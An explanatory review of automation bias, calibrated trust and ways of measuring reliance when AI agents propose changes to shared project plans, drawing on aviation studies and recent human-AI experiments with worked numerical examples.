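# Automation bias and calibrated trust when AI proposes changes to shared plans and workflows

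## What are automation bias and calibrated trust?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand. Both ideas grew out of research on pilots and other operators who supervise machines, and they now matter in office work, where AI systems have begun to propose changes to shared plans.

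Suppose a team of nine people is preparing a product launch. They work from a shared board of 40 tasks, and each task has an owner, a due date and links to the tasks that must finish before it can start. The project lead opens the board and finds that an AI agent has proposed merging two testing tasks, moving a task from Ana to Ben, and bringing the launch forward by a week. The proposal has an "approve" button below it. Project software is heading this way. *A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management* (2026) lists, as an emerging direction, planning agents that draw up roadmaps, allocate resources and submit the result for human approval.

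### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out several steps on its own towards a goal a person has set. The agent on the launch board might have read the tasks, the calendars and last month's test reports before writing its proposed change. A proposed change is an alteration to a plan, task structure, document or codebase that an AI suggests and a person can accept or refuse.

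Agents also ask for consent to their own actions. A permission prompt is a request to approve one action, such as running a command. A plan approval covers all the steps the agent intends to take, which may or may not affect the team's own plan. People who answer such requests all day tend to pay less attention to each one, an effect known as habituation. Some agents act without asking. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a calendar assistant that offers to book a study slot and waits for a yes, then two days later books a similar slot and reports it afterwards. In the paper's human study, a single misjudged intervention sharply reduced participants' trust.

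In this literature, trust is an attitude, the lead's expectation that the agent will do what the team needs. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the lead acts on what the agent suggests. Trust and reliance can easily differ. A lead who thinks highly of the agent may still refuse the new launch date because a customer has already booked a flight for the old one. Another lead may think little of the agent but approve its change because nobody has time to rework the plan by hand. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only as far as time, effort and circumstances allow. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to what people approve. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026)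 reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and warn against inferring good reliance from trust scores.

People can rely on AI too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Suppose one of the testing tasks covers the product on phones, the other covers payments, and the merged task would drop the payment tests. A lead who approves the merge over-relies on the agent. Under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right and better than one's own. A lead under-relies if the two tasks really are duplicates, merging them would save two days, and the lead refuses. Raees and Papangelis define under-reliance more simply as rejecting correct advice, which works well for questions with one right answer. Plans need the longer definition because a lead who turns down a good proposal in favour of an equally good plan has lost nothing.

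Aviation researchers instead divide the errors into commission and omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when the lead approves the faulty merge. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. Suppose a supplier's task has slipped by ten days and the agent's proposal does not mention it. The lead, who stopped reading through the whole board every Monday after the agent was introduced, does not find out until launch week. A log of approvals would include the commission error but not the omission error, so the rate at which people accept bad proposals measures only part of the harm from careless reliance.

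Over-reliance describes the outcome of a decision, whereas automation bias describes how the person reached it. A lead who approves the merge unread and happens to be right has shown the bias without causing harm. A lead can also approve a bad change without any bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the term applies only where evidence against the system's output was available. If the only objection to the reassignment is a holiday that Ben has told nobody about, the lead's approval is a mistake but not automation bias. For cases where the evidence was available, the paper distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, the lead never opens the two task descriptions, although they are a click away. In the strong form, the lead reads them, notices that the payment tests would disappear, and approves anyway because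 the lead assumes the agent knows better.

They also suggest leaving out errors that come from an unreasonable workload. That makes sense for their question, which is largely how far to blame the operator. It helps a designer less, because a lead who faces 60 proposals a day and approves them unread ends up with the same broken plan whether or not the error is called automation bias.

Calibrated trust is the usual remedy on offer, and it asks for more than a sensible overall opinion of the agent. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do and distrust when trust falls short of it. They then add some finer requirements:

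- Resolution is how far trust moves when capability moves. If an update takes the agent from half its proposals being sound to nearly all of them, and the lead's opinion barely shifts, resolution is poor.
- Functional specificity means trusting separate functions separately. An agent may be excellent at spotting duplicate tasks and hopeless at guessing how long Ben will need for something he has never done.
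- Temporal specificity means adjusting to the moment. The same agent deserves less trust in the week when half the team's calendars have failed to sync.

The launch proposal tests all of this at once, because it draws on at least three different skills and arrives with one button.

A lead whose trust is perfectly calibrated can still make the wrong decision about a particular proposal. If the agent is right nine times in ten, and the lead expects exactly that but approves everything, one approved change in ten is still bad. Raees and Papangelis therefore reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats trust, reliance and system capability as three separate quantities, and proposes an experiment to compare each with the other two.

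A proposed change is reviewable if its presentation lets a person see the change and its consequences in the time they have. For the lead, with ten minutes before a meeting, that could mean seeing at a glance that the payment tests would be removed and that Ben would have three tasks due on one day. A change is contestable if the people it affects can challenge it through a process that can change the outcome. Ben can contest the reassignment if his objection can send the task back to Ana, but not if he can only write in a comment box that nobody reads. The lead can easily be able to review a change that Ben cannot contest.

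### Where the ideas came from

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in aviation research in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots in simulated flights, they and their colleagues traced omission and commission errors to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the four years of joint work, Skitka explains what prompted the research. Airlines had introduced automated aids to reduce human error, and the aids were generally accurate, but she worried that they would also create new kinds of error that people make only when an aid is present.

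Participants in Skitka's first laboratory study knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges next to it were always right, so they knew which to trust when the two conflicted. The lead of a product launch has no source that is always right. The evidence is spread across the board, the calendars, and what only Ana and Ben know. This difference matters for any work that builds on the laboratory setting.

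Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as over-reliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse, and they named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They also defined abuse, in which designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. A company that lets an agent rearrange every board and leaves each project lead with an approve button, but no time to use it well, would fit that description.

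Lee and See then linked the attitude of trust to the automation's capability through "calibration," a term they credit to Muir (1987) and to Lee and Moray (1994). Their review opens with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. More trust would have helped in the mills but made matters worse on the ship, so Lee and See set the goal of matching trust to capability.

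The terms have since come into use in AI policy. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Requiring human approval therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful control by itself.

### How a change to a plan differs from a prediction

Research on AI advice has mostly studied single judgements that an experimenter can mark right or wrong, and a proposed change to a plan is hard to assess that way. All 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used objective measures of appropriate reliance, which require knowing which advice was correct, and 20 of the experiments studied novices.

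For one thing, the proposal combines a merge, a reassignment and a new date. The lead could accept or refuse each separately, which makes eight possible answers, but a single button allows only accepting everything or refusing everything. If the merge is sound and the reassignment is foolish, neither answer is right. The parts may also depend on each other. For example, the earlier date may be feasible only because the merge frees two days.

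A proposed change also affects tasks that depend on the ones it edits. Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, model a workflow as a graph whose points are tasks and whose arrows show dependencies. The "Manager Agent" they propose can add, remove or split tasks, redraw the arrows, and assign work to people or other AI systems. In this model, merging two tasks deletes a point and reattaches every arrow that touched it. Suppose the payment tests were due to finish on a Tuesday and the merged task finishes that Friday. Every task that was waiting only for the payment tests now starts three days later, in a plan that has one week less, yet none of those tasks appears in the proposal. Masters and colleagues note that coordination failures can cascade across a whole workflow in this way.

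A change can also affect people who did not ask for it, as when the lead approves a change that assigns work to Ben. In the formal model of Masters and colleagues, each worker has their own preferences, and the Manager Agent may be unable to see the preferences of the person it works for, let alone the detailed contents of the work. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, adds that once an AI system acts, its user must judge whether it should have acted as well as whether the result is correct. On a shared board, Ben may judge both differently from the lead.

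Finally, there is often no single right answer to check a decision against, even for experts. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. In one case, a detour to the north saved about three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel compared with a detour to the south, but the storm was drifting north-east. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route, and the researchers judged all of these choices acceptable. In a NASA report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues list safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort among the goals of flight planning and say it is unclear how planners trade them off. Choosing a launch date involves similar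 trade-offs, and once the team has launched in one week, nobody learns how the other week would have gone.

In another of the pilots' cases, the computer treated a weather forecast as certain and proposed a plainly worse plan, a route between two severe thunderstorms. Of the ten pilots who automatically received this suggestion, four chose that route, compared with one of the ten who had to sketch their own. The NASA report's "four times as many pilots" is a difference of three people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It is more informative that nine of the ten who received the suggestion first worked out quite different routes in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew the safer western route, rejected it over some turbulence late in the flight, and returned to the computer's proposal without weighing how uncertain the forecast was. One of them said afterwards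 that he would have preferred the western route. These were experienced professionals, each working alone on a simulated flight, and they had looked for alternatives, so failing to look cannot fully explain why people accept a bad plan.

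## How much checking is right, and how is reliance measured?

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that project leads rely too heavily on an agent. If 95% of the agent's proposals are sound, a perfect reviewer will approve 95% of them, which can look like rubber-stamping. A company checking for overreliance will probably still look at the approval rate first, because the software logs it.

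Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 proposals, of which 90 are sound. Reviewer A approves all 100 and is right 90 times. Reviewer B catches eight of the ten flawed proposals but also rejects 15 sound ones, and is right 83 times, so A is more accurate. But if the team loses ten hours for each flawed proposal accepted and one hour for each sound one rejected, it loses 100 hours with A and only 35 with B. Of those 35 hours, 20 come from the two flawed proposals B accepted and 15 from the sound ones B rejected.

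Two more reviewers are worth adding. C approves 77 proposals, exactly as many as B, but picks them at random. D refuses everything unread.

| Reviewer | Approved | Right decisions | Flaws accepted | Sound proposals rejected | Hours lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 77 | 83 | 2 | 15 | 35 |
| C (on average) | 77 | 72 | 8 | 21 | 98 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

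C approves changes at the same rate as B but loses almost as much time as A. D is right only ten times, yet it still loses the team less time than A does. This ranking depends on how much time each kind of error wastes. If both kinds wasted an hour, A would lose ten hours and B 17. B loses less time than A once an accepted flaw wastes about 1.9 times as much time as a needless rejection.

These totals leave out B's checking time. B saves 65 hours over 100 proposals, so checking saves time overall as long as it takes less than 39 minutes per proposal.

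### When a check is worth its cost

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the chance that a proposal has a flaw, d the chance that a check finds it, L the hours lost if it goes through, and c the hours the check takes. Approving unread has an expected cost of p × L. Checking costs c every time, and the flaws it misses still do their damage, so its expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper option when

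p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes six minutes (c = 0.1 hours) and finds 80% of flaws, and a missed flaw wastes five hours. If 4% of proposals are flawed, each check saves 0.16 hours on average and is worth doing. At 1% it saves 0.04 hours, less than the time it takes. The break-even point is 2.5%. A lead who reads less carefully after the agent improves from 4% to 1% may therefore be acting rationally. But even at 1%, a check is worth doing on a high-stakes proposal, where a missed flaw would waste more than 12.5 hours, as a wrong launch date easily could.

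L has to include the hours everyone loses. If Ben loses four of the five hours and the lead counts only the other one, checking looks like a waste of time even at 4%.

The rule also assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a sound proposal, but B rejected one in six. If each mistaken rejection wastes an hour and 4% of proposals are flawed, mistakes at that rate would waste 0.16 hours per proposal. That cancels the whole benefit of checking, even without counting the time B spends reading. A reviewer like B would do better to ask Ana a question than to reject the proposal.

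After reading a proposal, the lead still needs a threshold for refusing it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signal from noise, to derive the best threshold from the signal's frequency, the detector's sensitivity and the ratio of costs to benefits. If accepting a flawed proposal loses ten hours and refusing a sound one loses one, as with A and B, refusing is better when the chance of a flaw exceeds one in eleven, so a lead who is 85% sure that the merge is fine should still send it back.

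The flaw rate, p, is the hardest number to estimate, because a lead who stops checking proposals also stops learning how many are flawed. If checks catch 80% of flaws, it takes about 150 checks that find nothing to rule out a flaw rate of 2.5% with 95% confidence. This is a good reason to keep checking a few proposals at random even when checking all of them is no longer worthwhile.

People's estimates of p tend to lag behind the evidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people accept or decline an AI's output in grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the outputs, so the AI's accuracy was fixed within each task. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability,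 prescribes. They also carried estimates from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. An estimate ten points higher at the end of one task was associated with an estimate three to four points higher at the start of the next. The participants were individuals using a simulated assistant, but if project leads behave similarly, they will give an agent that is good at spotting duplicate tasks undeserved credit for its guess at how long Ben needs.

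### Scoring reliance against a right answer

Like the approval rate, the simplest research measures of reliance do not account for whether the AI was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. A third measure, the weight of advice, applies to quantities such as durations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as how far people shift towards the advice on a continuous scale. For example, a lead who expected ten days, reads "six" in the agent's proposal and settles on seven has moved three of a possible four days, a weight of 0.75.

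Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, bring correctness in. Their participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. The researchers set aside every case where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person then followed the AI or their own judgement. Two ratios remain:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
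- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Somebody who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. Somebody who ignores it gets the reverse, so the two scores have to be read together. In the experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who received plain advice scored 0.30 for AI reliance and 0.72 for self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because a self-reliance of 0.72 means that people switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (30%).

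The ratios also help show whether keeping a person involved gives better results than using the AI alone. For that, Schemmer and colleagues require the person to avoid AI errors more often than they reject good advice. With ratios of 0.30 and 0.72, people would have to be right where the AI is wrong about as often as the AI is right where they are wrong. If the AI is much better than they are, this won't happen, and the pair will do worse than the AI alone.

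Signal-detection measures separate how well people tell good advice from bad and how inclined they are to accept advice in general. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call the rate at which people follow correct advice the hit rate and the rate at which they follow wrong advice the false alarm rate. They use these rates to compute discrimination (d′) and response bias (c, which here is not the cost of a check). d′ is zero for someone who follows correct and wrong advice equally often, and c is negative for people inclined to accept advice. Across all 100 proposals, reviewer B has a d′ of about 1.8, while reviewer C, who has the same approval rate, has a d′ of zero.

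Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When people had first disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. They were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, but they usually kept their own answers. This reduced their accuracy, since the AI was right 77% of the time.

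A tendency to accept the AI's proposals is a fault only if the AI isn't accurate enough to justify it, and neither d′ nor c measures that. Berger and colleagues' model shows that accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when it is less accurate. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) models trust as the amount by which a person shifts their decision threshold after seeing the aid's output, divided by the best possible shift, so a ratio of 1 means trust is perfectly calibrated. In this model, when the person and the aid differ greatly in ability, only ratios close to 1 bring any benefit, and small errors in trust make the pair perform worse than the better of the two alone.

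A combined score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people can tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance, and there was no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When most advice is right, simply accepting more of it raises the combined score.

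### Putting a price on each kind of error

All these scores count every mistake equally, which is why A looked better than B. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures losses in payoffs instead. It compares people's payoffs with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person's own judgement, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the payoff an ideal decision-maker would get by using all the available information to choose between the AI's recommendation and the person's judgement in each case.

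They then ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to accept the AI's recommendation exactly as often as the real person did. The gap between that result and the benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few recommendations overall. The rest of the person's shortfall is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong ones.

Applied to the four reviewers, and assuming that an ideal reader could spot every flaw, the method gives this:

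- The benchmark is zero hours lost. The baseline is D's 90 hours, the cheaper of the two blanket policies.
- An ideal reviewer limited to B's 77 approvals would have to refuse 13 sound proposals, so B's reliance loss is 13 hours. The other 22 of B's 35 hours are discrimination loss.
- C has the same 13 hours of reliance loss and about 85 hours of discrimination loss.
- A's 100 hours are all reliance loss, because a reviewer who approves everything never chooses between proposals.

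Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance from baseline to benchmark so that experiments can be compared. Separating the losses matters because they have different remedies. A should approve less, but telling C to approve less or more would achieve very little.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, and lowering everyone's trust would not have fixed that.

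The framework needs a right answer, a payoff and a record of what the person would have done alone. It also needs enough similar cases to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could have known. Proposals on a launch board are nearly all different, and when every case is different, Guo and colleagues can only give upper and lower estimates of the benchmark.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who give an answer before seeing the AI's may hold on to it, which would make them look more independent than they are in ordinary use. A lead who had to draft a full launch plan before seeing the agent's would also have little reason to use the agent. Measures that rely on a first answer also miss omission errors, as approval logs do.

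Researchers also measure over-reliance more often than under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. D would get full marks on a test that measured only over-reliance.

### Why trust scores and behaviour come apart

Questionnaires are much easier to run than these methods. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI." People with higher scores switched to the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. A higher trust score is therefore a good sign only if the advice is mostly right.

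Behaviour can also change while the questionnaire score stays the same. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations, relative AI reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.39, a statistically borderline result, while average trust stayed at about 4.4. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on the AI more followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so the questionnaire score accounted for about 18% of the variance in behaviour.

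Part of the reason is that a questionnaire records one opinion of the whole system, while a lead decides on one proposal at a time. It would be more useful to ask for a number the team can compare with what happens, such as how many of the agent's next 20 proposals will be sound. Biswas and colleagues collected estimates of accuracy for this purpose and found that reliance followed perceived accuracy, regardless of actual accuracy.

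### Two designs for hard cases

On a real board, nobody labels proposals as sound or flawed, so most of these scores can't be calculated. An experimenter can get around this by planting errors, for example by writing two versions of a merge, one that keeps the payment tests and one that drops them, and showing each reviewer one version at random. Because the assignment is random, the difference in approval rates measures how well reviewers tell the sound version from the flawed one. A separate group working without the agent shows how many people would have dropped the tests anyway.

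Detection rates from experiments with frequent errors probably overstate how alert people are in ordinary work. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, so it would normally have given wrong advice on about two of 16 reviews. They chose the reviews so that it was wrong on eight, which gave them enough cases to analyse but meant that participants worked with an AI no more accurate than chance. By the checking rule, a reviewer who notices that half the proposals are flawed should read every one, while a reviewer who meets one flaw in 100 may be right not to. Realistic error rates are slow to study, though, because at 2% it takes 2,500 reviewed proposals to collect 50 flawed ones. A company that plants errors in live work must also catch the ones people approve before they do any damage.

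Planting errors doesn't work when several answers are acceptable, as with the pilots who could reasonably fly north or south of the storm. Experimenters can instead randomise which option the AI favours. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what. Participants carried out a realistic analysis with the coding agent Claude Code, as described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). A coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of four analytical decisions and a final recommendation. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants did not know that its preference had been assigned.

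Because a coin flip decides which option the agent recommends, reliance can be measured without knowing which option is right. Suppose 80% of leads prefer the earlier of two workable launch dates and ignore the agent. Their choices will match its recommendation 80% of the time when it recommends the earlier date and 20% of the time when it recommends the later one. The average is 50%, whatever the leads prefer, so any match rate above that reflects the agent's influence. Doubling the match rate and subtracting 100 gives the size of the effect in percentage points. In the trial, the 86% match rate on analytical decisions corresponds to an effect of 72 points.

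This kind of influence isn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible and an analyst may have changed course after hearing a good argument. The match rate doesn't distinguish analysts whom the agent persuaded from those who just went along.

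## Why do people accept AI suggestions without checking them?

People sometimes approve a proposal without reading it because they are busy with something else. Parasuraman and Manzey make this competition for attention central to their explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In a 1993 experiment they build on, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. People caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but 82% when its reliability kept switching between high and low. People who only had to watch the engine missed few failures in either case.

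A project lead who reads the agent's proposals during calls is doing two things at once, much like the people who had an aircraft to fly. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer on scans.

### How an aid makes people less watchful

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did the same monitoring task with and without an automated aid. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It missed six events and gave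 a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

Skitka's report to NASA gives the average results:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 that the aid missed | 2.4 missed (41%) | 0.2 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.9 instructions followed (65%) | No instruction to follow |
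| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the gap between the groups should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the other group on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. That is a good trade if all errors are equally serious, but a bad one if the 12 events include an engine fire.

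The students underestimated the aid. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They did no better than the other group on the joystick task, so they hadn't put the attention they saved into it, and they found the session just as difficult. Skitka concludes that people hand over the job of monitoring to the aid, even when they know it is imperfect.

Skitka then examined whether people who follow wrong instructions dismiss the conflicting information or never look at it. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined that a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. She told them how reliable each source was, and most followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. She also found no such preference in scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor. She took this as evidence that people mostly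 fail to look at the conflicting information.

The scenarios made it very easy to look at the evidence, though, because each student had both readings and their exact reliability on the page. A lead has to find the evidence and judge what it means. The pilots who flew between two thunderstorms did so even though they had looked at the evidence and worked out a safer route. Other experiments on automated aids also point to a third possibility, that people look at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

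In the reactor scenario, students instead leaned towards whichever source recommended shutting the reactor down, whether it was the computer or the gauges. A proposed change also recommends doing something, so a preference for action could make people more likely to accept it. But shutting down a reactor is also the cautious choice, while on a launch board caution usually means leaving the plan alone. In the car scenario, the preference for action disappeared when stopping meant pulling over in an unsafe part of town.

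### The effort of disagreeing

Disagreeing with an AI often takes more work than agreeing. A lead can approve an AI's launch proposal with one click, but refusing it may mean writing an explanation and drawing up an alternative.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such extra work in an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

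Participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through, a finding cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026. But they also rejected fewer figures that were already right. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept any figure, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Some may also have looked for the right figure and found that the AI's was correct.

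This shift would still hurt a team that loses far more time when it accepts a flawed suggestion than when it refuses a good one. A lead who must justify every refusal will probably refuse fewer suggestions, and will accept some that the team needed them to refuse.

Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules, so lack of effort doesn't explain most of the errors they missed. A lead who doesn't know that the bank requires separate payment tests will miss the problem with the merge, however carefully they read.

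### Rare flaws and repeated requests

People also get worse at spotting problems as the problems become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

These people looked every time, so this is a different problem from approving a proposal unread. It also complicates the checking rule, which assumes a fixed chance of finding a flaw. If an agent improves until only 1% of its proposals are flawed, a lead who still reads each one may find a smaller share of the flaws than before. But Wolfe and colleagues studied visual search, and reading a plan is slower and more deliberate.

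Repetition can dull attention even when a request matters. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetition. This suggests that habituation starts within a few requests, though lower brain activity doesn't prove that someone will wrongly click "approve".

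Skitka's second laboratory study fits this pattern. She added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid for half the participants, and they made as many errors as the rest. They may have grown used to the prompt, or it may have been useless from the start. She did not compare early responses with late ones, so the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others. Their attention may have faded, or they may have become faster with practice.

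### First options and polished work

A suggestion can also influence people who stop to think about it. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations countries that were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. This pull towards a starting value is called anchoring. If a random number can have this effect, a lead who sees the agent's proposed launch date before choosing one will probably choose a date closer to it than they otherwise would.

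A first impression of the agent itself may matter less. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI figures all right for some participants and all wrong for others, and found no clear difference in how people handled the next seven. Participants saw only ten figures, so the result is weak evidence about reputations that build up over months of working with an agent.

People may also accept AI suggestions because they take fluent, finished-looking work as a sign of quality. Reber and Schwarz (1999) found that people were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read. AI systems produce tidy work whether or not it is sound, so tidiness is a poor guide to its quality.

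*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes how accepting AI suggestions without checking them can go wrong. In the study, 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists had half an hour to work with a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute.

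By default, the agent built the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. For example, if it counted everyone who works long hours as a leaver, a model given people's hours would "predict" leaving almost perfectly, but its predictions would not be evidence of who actually leaves. The agent's notebook looked complete and reported an accuracy of 90% or more. Of the 15 participants whose notebooks presented a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

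The work's polish may have helped hide the problem, but the short deadline or a lack of expertise may have too. Ma and colleagues did not give anyone a rougher version of the same work, which would have helped separate these causes. The evidence that fluent wording makes people accept bad plans is therefore much weaker than the evidence on attention.

### Feeling that someone else is responsible

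Some people check less because they feel checking is no longer their job. In the 1999 experiment, students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (around 0.6). But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so students who had followed the aid all along may have described their attitude to match what they had done.

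Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a similar pattern in a simulator study of airline pilots. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers made some of the pilots accountable, it made no significant difference. The pilots who felt accountable may just have been more careful to begin with.

A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, had more success. Participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for the joystick task. By the same logic, a lead who is accountable only for meeting the launch date has little reason to check for missing payment tests.

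People may also defer to a system they doubt because doing so protects them. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider tools that predict reoffending especially reliable. They still preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this to institutional incentives and don't count it as automation bias. If the lead approves the agent's proposals mainly to have something to blame, correcting the lead's beliefs about the agent won't help.

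### Losing the practice that checking requires

The causes so far explain why reviewers miss flaws they could find by looking properly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation gradually undermines the ability to find them. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the system and take over when it failed.

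Taking over from the automation requires skills that operators develop by running the plant themselves. Physical skills fade without use. People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn which strategies work by trying them and seeing the results. An operator who mostly watches gets little of this practice, but still has to handle the unusual situations that the automation can't.

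Bainbridge also noticed that this problem can stay hidden for a generation. The first operators of an automated plant do well because they learned the job by hand, but their successors never learn it that way. She suggested that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators so rarely have to step in.

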